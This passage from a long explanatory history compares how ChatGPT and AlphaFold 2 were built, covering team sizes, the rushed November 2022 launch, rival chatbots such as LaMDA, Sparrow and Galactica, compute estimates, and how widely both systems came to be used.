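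These raters were contractors, and so outside contributors, but Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the raters did the task full time and that the group was kept small so the researchers could communicate closely with it. By working hours, the raters had as good a claim to belong to the core team as many of the authors. Ouyang and colleagues thanked 39 of them by name and wrote that the work would not have been possible without them.

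The InstructGPT raters marked whether each answer contained sexual or violent content and scored some answers for toxicity, mainly so that the researchers could evaluate the models. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had also hired the outsourcing firm Sama, where about three dozen workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for take-home pay of $2 an hour or less. OpenAI wanted the labels for training a filter that detects such text.

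The people who wrote the training text were by far the largest group of contributors. Brown and colleagues drew 60% of GPT-3's training from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. They took another 22% from pages that people had linked to and upvoted, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the available text, but they considered it high quality and trained the model on it more than three times. They used less than half of the Common Crawl text.

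GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion tokens, or roughly 180 billion words, not counting repeated passes over the same text. At 1,000 words an hour, writing that much would take 180 million hours, or 100,000 years of full-time work. Web pages contain a lot of copied and automatically generated text, so the true figure could be much lower, but it would still be far more than all the work that went into the models.

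Any rival could download Common Crawl and Wikipedia, just as any rival of DeepMind could download the Protein Data Bank. But only OpenAI had its raters' rankings and its customers' prompts. It had collected most of the prompts by releasing an imperfect model and recording what people asked it to do.

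## ChatGPT: the group that built it and the release of November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT for much the same reason it had released its first instruction-following model, to see what people would ask for. Researchers had worked on the chat model for most of a year, but the company released it about two weeks after deciding to do so. Participants remember that decision differently, and none has given the exact size of the group that built the model.

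### From web search to conversation

The chat project grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 system that searched the internet and wrote answers from what it found. John Schulman, who led OpenAI's reinforcement learning team and had worked on WebGPT, told Patel that answering questions leads naturally to conversation, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the system sometimes needs to ask for clarification. After the first version of WebGPT, it was clear to him that the next one should be conversational.

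The researchers built that version on GPT-3.5. At first it could still browse the web, but GPT-3.5 could already answer so many questions without browsing that the feature added little. They were more excited by how well it helped with code.

Conversation also made it easier to collect training examples. Schulman said that earlier models had to complete a text in a helpful way, which confused both the model and the people writing examples for it. Everyone has some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so both the trainers' examples and the model were more consistent.

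Early versions claimed abilities they didn't have, such as sending an email or ordering a car. The researchers wrote roughly 30 examples in which the model explained that it couldn't do such things. That was enough to stop most of the false claims, including those about abilities the examples didn't cover.

In August 2022 OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model. Researchers first fine-tuned it to follow instructions, because that was OpenAI's main reinforcement learning project at the time. The results were sometimes amazing and sometimes unhinged, and Schulman recalled that people forgot about chat for a while. The researchers later combined the chat and instruction-following examples to get the benefits of both.

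### One assistant instead of several tools

Other people at OpenAI were looking for a product to offer the public. Nick Turley, who became ChatGPT's head of product, told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that this was because OpenAI could reach most users only through the developers who paid for its API (*Nick Turley*). He said every change to the model broke those developers' programs, and OpenAI heard users' complaints second-hand.

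OpenAI therefore held a hackathon, in which volunteers built whatever they liked with GPT-4, including a bot that joined meetings and a tool for writing code. But whenever they tested a tool, people wanted to use it for something else. After a couple of months the volunteers gave up on specialised tools and decided to release something open-ended. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a debate over whether to focus on meetings, writing or coding, in which Schulman argued for keeping the program general, a position the test results would have supported.

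Evan Morikawa told Gergely Orosz that development began in the summer of 2022. OpenAI's product division, Applied, then had about 30 engineers, all working on the same code. A few of them moved into a room with some designers, some researchers and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Management gave the group its own code repository and computer cluster, and seated its members together. Turley remembered a more improvised group, which included someone from the supercomputing team who had once built an iPhone app, and a researcher who had written a little server code.

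The start date therefore depends on what one counts as the project. Research on the chat model began around the start of 2022, and work on a consumer product began that summer. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Turley said he thought the project hadn't started a few weeks before launch. That fits only the last stage, when the group was preparing ChatGPT itself for release.

### Releasing the older model first

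By November, staff who had used GPT-4 saw mostly flaws in GPT-3.5. Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that no one at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT, because a much smarter model already existed.

Outside testers weren't very excited either. Schulman remembered 30 or 40 friends and relatives of the staff, who liked the program but didn't rave about it. The Verge put the group at about 50, and Fedus, one of the researchers, recalled that about 10% of them used it every day, which would be about five people. Two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman described a larger group of about 200 paid testers in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. They were probably a separate group, since neither Schulman nor The Verge mentions paying anyone.

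Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least for a more polished program, especially after Meta had withdrawn its Galactica model within days of releasing it. Those who wanted to go ahead had several reasons:

- According to Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, some executives worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also expected users' reactions to the old model to help improve the new one.
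- Brockman wanted to test the computer systems that would have to serve GPT-4 to the public.
- Schulman told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that limited tests had shown ChatGPT to be somewhat more factual and safer than language models already on the market.

Roose's sources on the fear of rivals were anonymous, while the people who gave the other reasons spoke on the record. The anonymity doesn't make the fear less likely, since a company has little reason to publicize it.

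Accounts also differ on who decided. Roose describes an unexpected order from an executive in mid-November that confused some staff. Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, also pushed for an early release. Turley remembers declaring that the group would ship in ten days. These versions can all be partly true, because Schulman was a co-founder as well as the lead researcher, and his decision could have reached other staff as an order from above. Fedus and Kim's version deserves some extra weight because they credited someone else.

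Roose counted thirteen days from the order to the release, The Verge about two weeks, and Turley ten days. Thirteen days include about ten weekdays, so these accounts may agree. The group cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. According to Kim, much of the system already existed but nobody had tested its security, so the group spent much of the time red-teaming it, which means trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses.

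Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that everybody at the company sat down and tried to break the model. But according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. Leike may have been exaggerating, or people may have tested the model without knowing the release date.

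The night before the release, OpenAI was still undecided about whether to go ahead. Mark Chen, then a researcher at the company, recalled on its podcast that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. At about the same time, the group shortened the program's name from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to "ChatGPT".

### Eighty-seven names

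OpenAI (2022) thanked 87 people on its launch page without giving their roles, but the order of the names offers some clues. Schulman, Barret Zoph and Kim come first. The next nine, from Jacob Hilton to Shengjia Zhao, are in alphabetical order by first name, and the names after them are not. These twelve were probably the researchers who trained the chat model, since they include Schulman, Kim and Fedus.

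Turley is among the next seventeen names, which suggests that these were mostly the people who built the site. The list has no headings, so it is hard to tell where this second group ends. A likely place is just before Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, and Long Ouyang, the first author of the InstructGPT paper.

Most of the remaining 58 were probably listed for their work on the models and computers that the chat group used, though some may have worked directly on ChatGPT. At least 28 of them co-wrote the GPT-3, Codex or InstructGPT papers, compared with four of the first 29. The 58 also include Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, whom Altman credited with much of OpenAI's infrastructure.

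| Position in the list | People | Probable contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 12 | Trained the chat model |
| 13 to 29 | 17 | Built the site |
| 30 to 87 | 58 | Earlier models, infrastructure and other help |

The order of names is only a rough guide. Brockman is 53rd, although according to Morikawa he was in the room where the work began. Altman, Sutskever and Morikawa aren't on the list. The page also doesn't thank the trainers who wrote and ranked the conversations, although the InstructGPT paper thanked its raters.

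Adding Brockman to the first two groups gives a core team of about 30 people. This estimate is probably a little high, because Turley's volunteers had other jobs, but it fits the participants' vaguer descriptions, such as Morikawa's "small ChatGPT subteam".

By this count, ChatGPT's core team was larger than AlphaFold 2's, which had 15 to 20 people. It was also a larger share of its laboratory, about a tenth of OpenAI's staff compared with at most a fiftieth of DeepMind's. The gap is wider for credited contributors. OpenAI thanked more than a quarter of its staff, while about one in thirty people at DeepMind signed the *Nature* paper.

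The chat group needed less time than the AlphaFold 2 team. If all twelve researchers had worked on the model full time from January to November, and all seventeen builders from July, they would have put in 217 months, or about 18 years of work. That is an upper limit, because the researchers neglected chat for a while after August. A similarly generous estimate for AlphaFold 2 is 28 years. But the AlphaFold team designed and trained a new network from scratch, while the chat group started from GPT-3.5.

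### What was new and what was not

Hardly any of the technology was new. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on slightly different data. Customers could already use GPT-3.5 models through the API, and had been able to for at least six months according to Turley, or almost a year according to Leike. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT didn't score substantially differently from its predecessors on standard tests.

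The main technical novelty was the dialogue data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on answers suggested by the model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogues. To get rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. The researchers repeated the cycle of ranking and training several times.

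Fedus said that the conversational data had a big positive effect. According to OpenAI's launch page, the dialogue format let the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises, although it usually guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous question instead of asking. Nobody had told the model to describe itself as a language model trained by OpenAI, but it often did so because the trainers ranked such answers highly. They also preferred long answers, which made the model wordy.

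ChatGPT's most serious fault, stating false things with confidence, was harder to fix. OpenAI explained that the right answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers write example answers from their own knowledge. If a trainer's example gives the date of an obscure battle and the model has never learned that date, the example teaches it to state dates it hasn't learned.

Anyone could also use ChatGPT for free on a web page, while GPT-3.5's earlier users had been mostly developers. Users didn't need to know how to write prompts that would steer a pretrained model, since ChatGPT accepted ordinary questions and they could correct a poor answer by replying to it. OpenAI didn't put people on a waiting list. Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT* includes this among the accidental decisions that proved important.

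Turley thinks anyone with access to the API could have built something similar to ChatGPT first, if not quite as good, and that it would have become popular. Schulman was more cautious. He told Patel that an outsider who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 would have got fairly close, but only after several rounds of training and correction. An instruction-following model that OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT would also have come close if it had been given a chat window, though it was worse at recognising its own limits.

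Schulman later went much further. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him as saying that "a few people" could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019, given full hindsight. TeamDay concludes that neither team size nor computing power held anyone back. That goes beyond the quotation, since GPT-3 took millions of GPU-hours to train and a small group would have needed a similar amount unless hindsight also showed it a much more efficient method. Schulman's remark is more plausible as a claim about knowledge, because a few people can often repeat a result once others have found out what works, as the OpenFold group did with AlphaFold 2.

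### Five days to a million users

On 30 November 2022 Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter, and OpenAI published a blog post. Employees called it a "low-key research preview" and expected few users. *The Verge* describes a poll in which most employees guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. *The Atlantic* reports that staff bet on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest bet was 100,000. The two reports may describe the same event, if the million was a suggestion that nobody bet on. *Big Tech Muscles In* (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Brockman expected one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes at most.

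ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. The highest bet had been 100,000 within a week. Turley said that on the first day he wondered whether his dashboard was wrong, and on the second he thought it might be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. On the third he expected interest to fade, but by the fourth he believed ChatGPT would change the world.

The service kept failing. The Verge reported that users in Japan crashed the site within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Turley recalled running out of GPUs and database connections, and some of OpenAI's suppliers limited how many requests it could send them. One of the worst bottlenecks was the login system, which Brockman found absurd at a company building such advanced technology.

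People from well beyond the group that built ChatGPT helped keep it running. Weise and colleagues describe engineers hurrying to take computing power from other projects. OpenAI's researchers also had more efficient code for running the model than the public service was using, and several people worked to transfer those improvements. A start-up with the same 30 people would have had neither the extra computing power nor the faster code. Even so, the site was often down through the winter holidays.

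Altman tried to keep expectations low. When Brockman tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to Roose's sources. At the company's Christmas party he told staff he expected the excitement to die down.

Two people told Roose that by the end of January ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Other accounts, including those of Weise and colleagues and of Orosz, give 100 million users by about then. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a note on Roose's article, trusted the lower number more and traced the higher one to SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic from data collected by browser extensions. Thirty million is the safer figure for the first two months, though the two figures may measure different things, such as account holders and visitors.

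Altman had said that an average conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing. If each of the five million daily visits was one conversation at five cents, OpenAI was spending $250,000 a day. At the start of February it announced a subscription at $20 a month. Turley said the subscription was originally meant to reduce demand, by separating serious users from casual ones while the service kept breaking down. To help choose the price, he found a four-question survey through Google and posted it to ChatGPT users on the chat service Discord.

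## Rival groups with similar data, models or computers

DeepMind and OpenAI each had several advantages at once, so their successes alone can't show which ones mattered. Other groups had some of these advantages but not others. The laboratories that competed with DeepMind at CASP14 had the same public data, and Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had all built chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

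### The same data at CASP14

Everyone who entered CASP14 could use the Protein Data Bank and the public sequence databases, and knew DeepMind's earlier method. Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that DeepMind's two talks at the 2018 contest had given enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away.

The runner-up in 2020 was David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, whose system, trRosetta, was very similar to AlphaFold 1. In earlier rounds Baker's group and Yang Zhang's had often finished close together at the top, but AlphaFold 2 scored far higher than either. For some proteins the next best method scored about 20 GDT, roughly what a random guess gets, and AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90.

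Academic research was moving at about the speed AlQuraishi had expected, but DeepMind had got years ahead of it with the same data. In 2018 he had forecast that the field would reach a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and he thought the runner-up's results in 2020 were in line with that.

Academics also had some of the ideas. AlQuraishi had built RGN, a network that predicted structure from sequence in one trainable system, and John Ingraham and colleagues developed another, NEMO, at about the same time. Neither could compete with the established methods, because both used single sequences or only limited evolutionary information. AlQuraishi conceded that this may have been a strategic mistake. His group had also spent two years on networks that handle a protein the same way however it is rotated, but the amount of computing these need slowed the work. AlphaFold 2 combined a fully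 trainable system with complete alignments, which no other group had done successfully.

### RoseTTAFold, five and a half months later

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 conference in a talk that AlQuraishi complained "barely resembled a methods talk". The talk did outline the method, and Baker's laboratory set out to see how much they could achieve with it. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) introduced the resulting system, RoseTTAFold. It used five ideas from the talk: starting from the raw alignment, replacing an older type of network with attention, passing information back and forth between the sequences and the pairs of residues, refining the atoms' positions with a network whose output rotates with its input, and training the whole system at once.

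With no published method to copy, they tried a wide variety of ways for the parts to exchange information. A version with two tracks, one for the alignment and one for the pair distances, did considerably better than trRosetta.

They then added a third track that holds a three-dimensional model of the protein's backbone. If the alignment suggests that residues 12 and 80 touch, but the current model places them 20 ångströms apart, the network can use the disagreement to repeatedly revise its reading of the alignment, the distance estimate or the model. A two-track network doesn't yet have a model to compare with the alignment. AlphaFold 2 builds its shape only after it has finished processing the two tables, although recycling then sends the result back to the start.

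Baek and colleagues added a third track of their own, which made their model more accurate than a two-track version trained on the same data. They wrongly assumed that AlphaFold 2 refined its structures with a published design called the SE(3)-equivariant Transformer. DeepMind had in fact invented a different operation, and removing it lowered AlphaFold 2's accuracy by only about two GDT points. Baek and colleagues came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy anyway, so the details of that part can't have been critical.

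RoseTTAFold beat every CASP14 entrant except AlphaFold 2 on the contest's proteins. Its more confident predictions, those with an estimated accuracy above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average error of 2.6 ångströms on those proteins. AlQuraishi put AlphaFold 2's median error at 1.6 ångströms by a similar measure, with its less confident predictions included.

A blind test is better evidence of RoseTTAFold's accuracy, because the Washington group already knew the structures of the CASP14 proteins. From 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the CASP14 results, RoseTTAFold took part in CAMEO, which tests automatic prediction servers on new structures as experimenters submit them to the PDB. Over the next five weeks, it did better on 69 medium and hard proteins than all the other servers, which did not include AlphaFold 2.

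Baek and colleagues took four sets of X-ray data that other researchers had been unable to turn into structures using known proteins as a guide. RoseTTAFold's predictions made all four solvable, while trRosetta's did not. RoseTTAFold could also predict how two or three proteins fit together, although it had trained only on single chains. The version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind entered at CASP14 predicted only single chains.

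The paper came out on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper, and has 32 authors to DeepMind's 34. The 32 came from universities and institutes in five countries, and only about eight worked at the University of Washington. Many of the others worked in laboratories that determine structures by experiment, and they probably contributed data or tested the predictions. The group that designed the network was therefore probably smaller than AlphaFold 2's core team.

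The RoseTTAFold team also had much less hardware. DeepMind reported using several GPUs for days on a single CASP14 prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one gaming card for a protein of under 400 residues, after a 90-minute database search. The available memory was too small to train the network on whole proteins, so Baek and colleagues trained it on pieces totalling 260 residues and gave it at most 1,000 related sequences, even when more than 10,000 existed.

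The RoseTTAFold team listed limited hardware as one possible reason their model was less accurate than AlphaFold 2. The other possible reasons were differences in design or training, and DeepMind's heavier use of its network for each prediction. Memory probably limited the size of the team's network more than the size of the protein pieces they trained it on, since DeepMind did most of its own training on pieces of 256 residues.

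Baker's modest university group thus closed much of the gap with AlphaFold 2 in less than six months, after learning from a conference talk that the problem was solvable and roughly how. DeepMind had needed years of failed ideas to find this out. AlQuraishi distinguished scientific problems from engineering problems by whether people have this kind of knowledge. In an engineering problem, competent people know what has to be done, however much work it takes. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody could say whether accurate prediction would take a year, a decade or a century.

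### Why a university did not get there first

AlQuraishi put the members of the AlphaFold team first among his reasons. He thought that even a different group inside DeepMind would probably have got a different result. This is difficult to test because DeepMind did not put two teams on the problem. RoseTTAFold shows that other people could build something similar from an outline, but not that they could have come up with the outline themselves.

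He called organisation the key factor after the individuals, partly because of **experience**. DeepMind's researchers were professionals who did the same job for years with little administration, while university laboratories constantly lose students and postdoctoral researchers. The AlphaFold project had turnover too, since eight of the AlphaFold 1 authors are missing from the AlphaFold 2 paper. But the eleven who stayed, including Jumper, could apply what they had learned about failed ideas to the new system.

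Incentives are another part of the explanation. The summary of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind sent to the CASP organisers had 18 joint first authors, which AlQuraishi thought reflected a system of rewards "wholly foreign to academia". University researchers have to build individual reputations, however willing they are to collaborate. A university group still produced RoseTTAFold quickly with a conventional author list, Baek first and Baker last, but it was following a route it knew to be good and could expect a publishable result within months. Academic incentives would have been a bigger obstacle during the long period when AlphaFold 2 did no better than DeepMind's previous system, because a doctoral student has little reason to spend a year on one component of such a project and become its seventh author.

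**Scattered effort** is the explanation with the strongest evidence, since separate laboratories were each working on parts of the eventual answer. The ablations help explain why that was such a handicap, because several parts of AlphaFold 2 were much more valuable together than the results of removing them one at a time suggest. Laboratories that test each new idea separately, on top of an older system, may see little or no gain and drop an idea that would have worked well alongside four others.

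AlQuraishi also warned against underestimating resources, and his own group had been short of computing power. Money probably mattered most during the search for the design, which used far more computing than the final training run. It mattered less to Baker's group, which could skip most of the search.

He did not want universities to become copies of DeepMind. A large coordinated team is good at answering a question, he argued, but in most of biology the interesting part is finding the question. He also thought that if several laboratories had taken ten years to solve the problem, instead of DeepMind's four, they would have published many ideas along the way, some of them useful elsewhere. Once someone has solved a problem, journals take little interest in a second solution. Even so, he would not have traded AlphaFold 2 for those ideas.

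### The chatbot Google didn't release

Google's first serious attempt at a general chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* covers most of this history. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who later joined him, recalled that De Freitas recruited helpers who were supposed to spend a fifth of their time on the project but neglected their regular jobs for it.

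Google published an 11-author paper on the chatbot Meena in 2020. Meena's training text was 40 billion words of public social media conversations. As a side project at Google, Meena could also use the company's computers. It trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores, using more than 40 times as many core-hours as AlphaFold 2's final run.

The team wanted to release Meena, at least in a limited form. According to Gaurav Nemade, its product manager until 2020, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer then tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked the two men to stay but did not promise a release.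 They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.

People who were at Google have since given different reasons for the refusals:

- Nemade blamed fear of bad publicity, and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into praising Hitler in 2016 (Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*).
- Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said that perhaps half the people at Google thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business, according to Windows Central.
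- Pichai said that Google was waiting for better quality, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*.
- Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, said that an internal chatbot didn't always get things right by the standards of search and had some safety problems, as Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) reported.

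Google's executives mostly cite quality, and the people who left mostly cite fear, as one would expect. Quality was a problem, since tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that didn't exist. But ChatGPT also invented facts, and millions of people used it anyway. Google was comparing its chatbot with its own search engine, and it had far more to lose than OpenAI if the chatbot embarrassed it. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising.

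Some former insiders say Google already had the equivalent of ChatGPT. Suleyman called LaMDA "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT", ITPro reported. Schulman disagreed, telling Patel that Meena and LaMDA were closer to pretrained models specialised for chat. Schulman said they were very good at taking on a persona for fun but not much use for practical work such as restructuring a program.

The public record fits Schulman's description better. When Pichai demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021, it answered questions as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. When De Freitas and Shazeer were free to release whatever they liked, they released a role-playing service. It came out in 2022, the same year as ChatGPT, and had nothing like the same effect. Google might have released a popular chatbot in 2021, but it would probably have been a different kind of product from ChatGPT.

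### Sparrow, Claude and Galactica

DeepMind had a closer match, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who built research software there and now leads Codex at OpenAI. He said on X that he had worked on LMChat, a chat program that was essentially ChatGPT a year early. Jay (2026), in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*, also reports Sottiaux's explanation that Google was too nervous to release it and that DeepMind was not allowed to launch products that might hurt Google's business.

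Sottiaux was recalling events from about five years earlier, but DeepMind did publish a paper on one chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022. DeepMind trained Sparrow on human feedback, using the same general method as OpenAI. Sparrow could also search the web for evidence, and a separate part of its training taught it to follow 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind presented Sparrow as research and didn't open it to the public.

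Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had even more in common with OpenAI. In April 2022 it published a paper on training an assistant with human feedback. Eight of the paper's 31 authors had also co-written the GPT-3 paper, so they had direct experience of building the model from which ChatGPT descends. Anthropic had raised about $700 million by then. It finished training a first version of its assistant, Claude, in the summer of 2022, but held it back to do more safety testing and because it was wary of setting off a race between laboratories. It released Claude in March 2023.

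Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, failed for a different reason. Meta put it on a free public website on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Meta had trained it on millions of scientific papers and other reference material, and promoted it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users quickly showed that it would write authoritative-looking nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the site down within three days.

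The figures for the rivals in this table come from the papers that introduced them. The model sizes are for the largest version of each.

| System | Laboratory | People named | Parameters | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | 11 | 2.6 billion | None |
| LaMDA | Google | 60 | 137 billion | Limited demonstrations from August 2022 |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | 34 | 70 billion | None |
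| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic | 31 | 52 billion | March 2023, as Claude |
| Galactica | Meta | 9 | 120 billion | November 2022, withdrawn within three days |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 87 | Unpublished | 30 November 2022 |

Team size doesn't distinguish ChatGPT from the others. The 87 names include many people who had worked only on earlier models, and the core team of about 30 was similar in size to the author lists for Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant. Galactica, which had the worst reception, had the fewest authors.

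Computing power doesn't explain the difference either, since Google and Meta had at least as much as OpenAI. Only OpenAI had a general assistant trained on human preferences that anyone could use. Sparrow and Claude were also general assistants trained this way, but they hadn't been released to the public. Meta did release Galactica, but it wasn't trained on human preferences or designed for conversation, and Meta made much bolder promises about it than OpenAI made about ChatGPT, which it presented as a "low-key research preview".

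A big company's caution can explain why Google waited to release an assistant, but Anthropic also waited, though it was smaller than OpenAI and had no search business to protect. Staff at OpenAI were divided about releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI could easily have decided against it, and Anthropic or another laboratory might well then have released a similar assistant first.

No other group was close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2020, and rivals needed DeepMind's ideas to catch up. OpenAI's rivals, by contrast, already had working assistants when ChatGPT was released.

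### Could a few people have done it in 2018?

In December 2025, Schulman said that a few people with full hindsight could have matched GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. In TeamDay's quotation, he pointed to nanoGPT, a program he said one person wrote on one computer in half a year. He also imagined a future single-file version of ChatGPT that would collect its own training text from the web and train itself in a day.

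NanoGPT is weak evidence that a small team could build GPT-3.5. It is a short, clear program for training GPT models, best known for reproducing the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. It shows that the code can be simple, but writing the code was only part of the work of making GPT-3.5, and a team also needs the computing power to train the model.

The formula that Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3 gives an idea of how much. Suppose the small group had one machine with eight GPUs of the kind available in 2018, each performing 30 trillion useful operations a second:

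operations in half a year = 8 × 30 trillion × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹

GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, 83 times as many. A few people could still have trained it on 83 such machines, but they would have needed the same $4.4 million and a way to split a huge model across hundreds of chips.

With hindsight, the group might have spent less. It would have known, for example, that preference training can make up for size, as it did for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which is slightly smaller than the GPT-2 of 2019. Pretraining that model on 300 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, which one machine could have done in under four months. The reward model that OpenAI used with it had 6 billion parameters and would have taken the same machine another 17 months. Four machines could have pretrained both in half a year, for less than $200,000.

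That would have produced an assistant whose answers people preferred to GPT-3's, which would have been astonishing in 2019. It would still have fallen short of GPT-3.5, because such a small model stores much less knowledge.

Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft released in 2024, gives a better idea of what it takes to reach GPT-3.5's level. It has only 3.8 billion parameters, and Microsoft reported that it matched GPT-3.5 on standard tests. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10²² operations by the same formula. That is a quarter of GPT-3's total, and 20 of the eight-GPU machines could have done it in half a year for about $1 million. But part of the training text came from larger language models, and nobody could have got that text in 2019.

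A few people with about $1 million to $5 million in computing could plausibly have come close to GPT-3.5 in 2019, if they had known exactly what to do. They would also have needed people to write and rank answers, and would have had to write for themselves the kind of prompts that OpenAI later got from its customers. The main methods had been public since 2017, when the papers on the Transformer and on learning from human preferences came out.

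So Schulman's claim holds up fairly well if "a few people" means a few well-funded people. But it depends mostly on the condition of full hindsight, and in 2019 even Schulman, who would later lead the creation of ChatGPT, did not know enough to try. He told Patel that when OpenAI finished GPT-2 he already believed in scaling but wasn't sure that it would revolutionise everything. He redirected his own work and his team's towards language models only after GPT-3.

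OpenAI also had the small groups of talented people that his scenario calls for. By his account, its researchers worked in the early days in groups of one to three, on projects that suited their tastes. One project, Universe, tried to train a general agent on a large collection of video games and web tasks. It failed, and he now thinks it was the right idea a decade too early. None of these groups built a GPT-3.5, because nobody yet knew which of the many plausible projects to pursue.

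## How widely the two systems were used and what they changed

By the end of 2025 more than three million people had used AlphaFold 2, and a year later more than a billion were using ChatGPT every week. It is harder to say how much either program changed what its users did. Researchers have studied this more closely for AlphaFold 2, because public archives record which proteins biologists work on.

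### A free database of predictions

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021. That month it also opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which maintains public data for biologists. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), the database began with 365,000 structures, including those of almost all human proteins. DeepMind added 560,000 that December, and in July 2022 it expanded the collection to over 200 million, covering nearly every protein then known. By September 2026 the home page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gave the total as over 260 million. Experimenters had determined about 170,000 structures in the half-century before CASP14.

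The AlphaFold database may no longer be the largest of its kind. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas of predictions from a newer program, ESMFold2.

In November 2025, DeepMind said AlphaFold had over 3 million users in more than 190 countries. *Five years on, Google DeepMind’s AlphaFold shows why science may be AI’s killer app* (Kahn, 2025) reported 3.3 million a few days later. The figures don't distinguish daily users from people who looked up one protein. Still, about 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to the Protein Data Bank (PDB), so most AlphaFold users must work in other fields.

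By April 2026 the *Nature* paper had more than 47,000 citations on Google Scholar. Hill and Stein note that many came from computer scientists working on similar programs.

DeepMind also claims that more than 200,000 papers used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The figure appears to come from *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. But the study found only about 41,000 papers that cite AlphaFold 2's core publications directly, so most of the 200,000 must be papers that cite other papers that cite AlphaFold 2, which is a much looser connection.

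In 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. David Baker, whose laboratory had come second at CASP14, won the other half for designing new proteins. Hill and Stein call the award unusually early. At most three people can share a Nobel Prize, so the number of winners does not reflect how many people did the work.

### What biologists did with the predictions

The economists Hill and Stein wanted to know whether biologists would stop determining structures by experiment once they could look up a prediction. They counted 61,638 protein structures deposited in the PDB between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out coronavirus proteins and near-identical batches. The rate of deposits didn't fall after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data that researchers had collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing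 old projects.

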